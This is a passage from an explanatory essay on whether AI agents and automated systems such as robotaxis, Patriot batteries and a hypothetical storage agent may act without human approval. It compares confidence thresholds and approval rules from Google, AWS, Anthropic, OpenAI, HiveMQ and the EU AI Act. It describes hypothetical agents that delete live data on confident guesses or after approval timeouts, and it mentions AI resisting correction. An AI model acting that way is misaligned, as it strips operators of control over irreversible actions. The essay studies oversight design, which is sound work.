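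A robotaxi also has no time to wait for human approval before braking in an emergency. At 30 miles an hour, it travels about 27 metres in the two seconds a remote driver might need to see a pedestrian and brake. Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, lets its cars request help from remote staff in confusing situations such as a blocked lane, but the cars brake on their own.

Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driving without a human at the wheel, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. The cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Waymo was studying its own product, and the evidence is stronger for injuries than for deaths, which are much rarer.

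A robotaxi can have a good average safety record and still act on a mistaken classification. In San Francisco in October 2023, another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a competitor of Waymo. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Pulling over is normally the safe thing to do after a crash, but the software had wrongly classified this one as a side impact, and the car dragged her about six metres as it moved to the kerb. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month.

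### The Patriot shootdowns

The American Patriot air-defence system had a similar reason to act fast, because its operators have very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. In April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile.

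People were involved in the first shootdown, but they could do little to check the system's classification. According to the British inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working, and the crew had no other good source of information. The inquiry also found that the criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile were too broad, given the weapons Iraq was known to have.

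The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators had been taught to trust the software. That approach suited the heavy missile attacks the Army had prepared for. In Iraq, however, Patriot units faced nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

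Even a very low error rate can cause disasters in those conditions. Suppose the batteries observe friendly aircraft a million times and mistake them for missiles once in every 100,000 observations. They then raise ten false alarms alongside nine real ones, so more than half of the alarms are wrong even though the software is right about friendly aircraft 99.999% of the time. A storage agent has the same problem if it searches thousands of live databases for a handful of unused copies.

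### A tested record or certainty in the case

The defibrillator, the F-16 system and the robotaxi were each allowed to act without review on a narrow task after tests in conditions close to those they would meet. None of them received that permission by reporting high confidence in a particular case. Patriot also had a track record, but it came from a different kind of war than the one in which it was later used.

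A supporter of confidence thresholds can fairly reply that this contrast is too sharp. A defibrillator that shocks above a certain score is also using a threshold, and tests measure how often those shocks are wrong. The storage company could likewise test the agent and its 95% cut-off together on past deletions, but it couldn't rely on a cut-off taken from another task.

Doing nothing for a patient in ventricular fibrillation is usually fatal, whereas leaving an unused database in place just takes up some disk space. The defibrillator example therefore supports unreviewed action mainly where doing nothing is also dangerous.

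Google has applied something like the defibrillator's standard to AI agents that repair its own services. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes levels of autonomy, including level 2, where the agent proposes a repair and a person approves it, and level 3, where it acts alone in specific, well-defined situations. An agent moves up only after sustained, statistically significant success on incidents for which human experts have verified the right repair. If that repair is to roll back a particular version of a particular program, a vague suggestion to "rollback" is graded as wrong.

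Separate software then checks each action. It does a dry run, confirms that the action addresses an open incident, and scores the risk under current conditions. For example, moving traffic away from a group of servers may be harmless on a quiet morning but dangerous when regional traffic peaks. If the risk score is high, the software sends the action to a person, whatever the agent's level. The agents log their confidence for engineers to examine, but promotion to a higher level depends on their track record. Google's main repair agent currently acts alone only on minor incidents, and people approve critical operations.

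### Rules that ignore confidence

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* requires a person to approve every irreversible action, regardless of the agent's confidence. It recommends enforcing this in software that the agent must pass through before it can act. The approver should see a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact, and a history of the agent's actions.

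Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave, and it also focuses on the action rather than on Claude's certainty. Anthropic recognises that waiting for people can waste a lot of time on long jobs, so it wants Claude to reduce the delay, for example by making choices that people can reverse. But it wants Claude to be especially careful before potentially destructive actions, because that is when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. The constitution leaves the decision to Claude's judgement and sets no numerical threshold.

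Anthropic is stricter about an AI that resists human correction. It wants Claude not to resist even if Claude is confident and happens to be right, because people don't have Claude's evidence and need to be able to trust it anyway. An ordinary deletion is a much smaller matter, but the storage company's manager also lacks the agent's evidence and needs to be able to trust it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, override its output and stop it. The oversight must fit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. These duties were postponed and now begin in December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An agent that clears storage would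 not usually count as high-risk.

The Article doesn't generally require anyone to approve an action beforehand. But when software identifies people remotely from their faces or other features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, even if the matching score is high. There are some exceptions for policing and border control.

### Rules in which doubt adds a review

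OpenAI gives uncertainty a larger role. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec told OpenAI's models to minimise side effects, "especially irreversible ones", and to consider making a backup or doing a trial run first. If a user wanted old promotional emails deleted, the model was to suggest archiving them instead. Models were to stay within the scope the user had agreed to, even if going further seemed to benefit the user. OpenAI also warned against asking for confirmation too often, since users who have to confirm trivial actions may start confirming everything.

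OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision expanded the guidance on side effects, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as the document describes. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the rule on controlling side effects has moved to a lower level, where users can explicitly override it. He regrets the change, though it may matter little in practice because users could already authorise a lot.

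Under the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear, sensitive or expensive. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the German technology site KIberblick, gives OpenAI's example of an agent that pays bills automatically but asks first if the payee's bank details have changed. Even if the agent is 99% sure that the payee has simply switched banks, it should ask, because changed details are a common sign of fraud and the payee's real account number is easy to check.

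In another passage, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says a model shouldn't treat its prediction of what a user would decide as a decision the user has already made.

### Rules in which confidence removes a review

HiveMQ sells software that connects factory equipment and offers a tool for building agents. Its *Set Human Oversight* describes three "lanes" for an agent's actions. The agent acts alone in the autonomous lane, asks and waits for a limited time in the supervised lane, and needs a person's approval in the controlled lane. A new agent doesn't ask for any approval until the customer changes the settings.

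In HiveMQ's sample settings, an action assigned to the autonomous lane stays there only if the agent is at least 95% confident. Otherwise it moves to a stricter lane, so the threshold adds reviews when the agent is in doubt. A customer can also attach a condition to a particular action so that the agent asks for approval only when its confidence is below 85%. If that action would otherwise need approval every time, this threshold removes reviews. Whether a threshold makes an agent safer therefore depends on whether the action would have been reviewed without it.

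HiveMQ advises against using this freedom for the worst cases. It recommends the controlled lane for deleting records and for anything another system acts on immediately, such as an email to a customer. Customers may relax the rule for high-risk actions if the agent has a long record they trust, but never for critical ones. As at Google, an agent gets more freedom for a good record than for a single confident judgement.

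New products make it easy to build such thresholds without following this advice. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) describes a service that quickly answers narrow questions for agents, including which action to take next. For a yes-or-no question, it returns a probability. In *Release*, Willison (2026) gives an example in which the service returned a probability of 0.0 that a photograph of two pelicans contained any mammals. That answer is fine for the photograph, but if an agent reported a 0.0 probability that a database was live, and the company took it literally, the expected loss from deletion would be zero however valuable the data.

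Saha (2026) warns in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* that people often keep the default cut-off of 0.50 without checking whether it suits their task. That cut-off is much too low for deletions, where a mistake usually does far more harm than a correct deletion does good.

### The storage company at night

The rules differ most when nobody is available to review a request. Suppose the storage agent works at 3 a.m. and the company cancels any request that nobody approves. All three rules in the table let the agent delete scratch databases that nobody has read for ninety days, but the second requires a review if the agent's confidence is below 90%. The third also lets the agent delete any database if it is at least 95% confident.

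| Rule | Untagged database, 97%, engineer on duty | Untagged database, 97%, nobody answers | Untagged database, 80%, nobody answers | Scratch database, 55%, nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence plays no part | Engineer decides | Database stays | Database stays | Agent deletes |
| Doubt adds a review | Engineer decides | Database stays | Database stays | Database stays |
| Confidence removes a review | Agent deletes | Agent deletes | Database stays | Agent deletes |

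The timeout setting could undo most of this protection, so it probably matters more than whether the confidence threshold is 95% or 97%. By default, HiveMQ continues after five minutes without a response, as if a person had approved the action. With that setting, every "database stays" in the table becomes a deletion. HiveMQ recommends rejection instead for controlled actions, and AWS recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back on a safe default.

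Rejection is a safe default only if doing nothing is safe. In one of HiveMQ's examples, an agent requests approval to stop a production line after failed quality checks. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the line keeps running. That may be right if the worst result is scrap metal, but not if the factory makes brake parts and ships them within the hour.

The storage company faces the same problem on the night its disk fills up. Suppose it would lose $20,000 in orders by morning, and a wrong deletion would cost $200,000. If the agent's 97% confidence is accurate, deleting the database has an expected loss of $6,000. The first two rules would leave the database alone, which costs the company $14,000 more on average. This is the strongest argument for letting confidence decide, but it depends on the agent's accuracy. If the agent is right less than 90% of the time, deletion is the worse choice.

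The company can avoid gambling on deletion by giving the agent a narrow emergency permission, as hospitals and air forces have done with their machines. For example, the agent could rent up to $200 of extra storage whenever the disk is nearly full and nobody answers. This would keep the database intact until the engineer arrived in the morning, and it would cost far less than the lost orders or the expected loss from deletion. The company can also rehearse the procedure on a test server as often as it likes.
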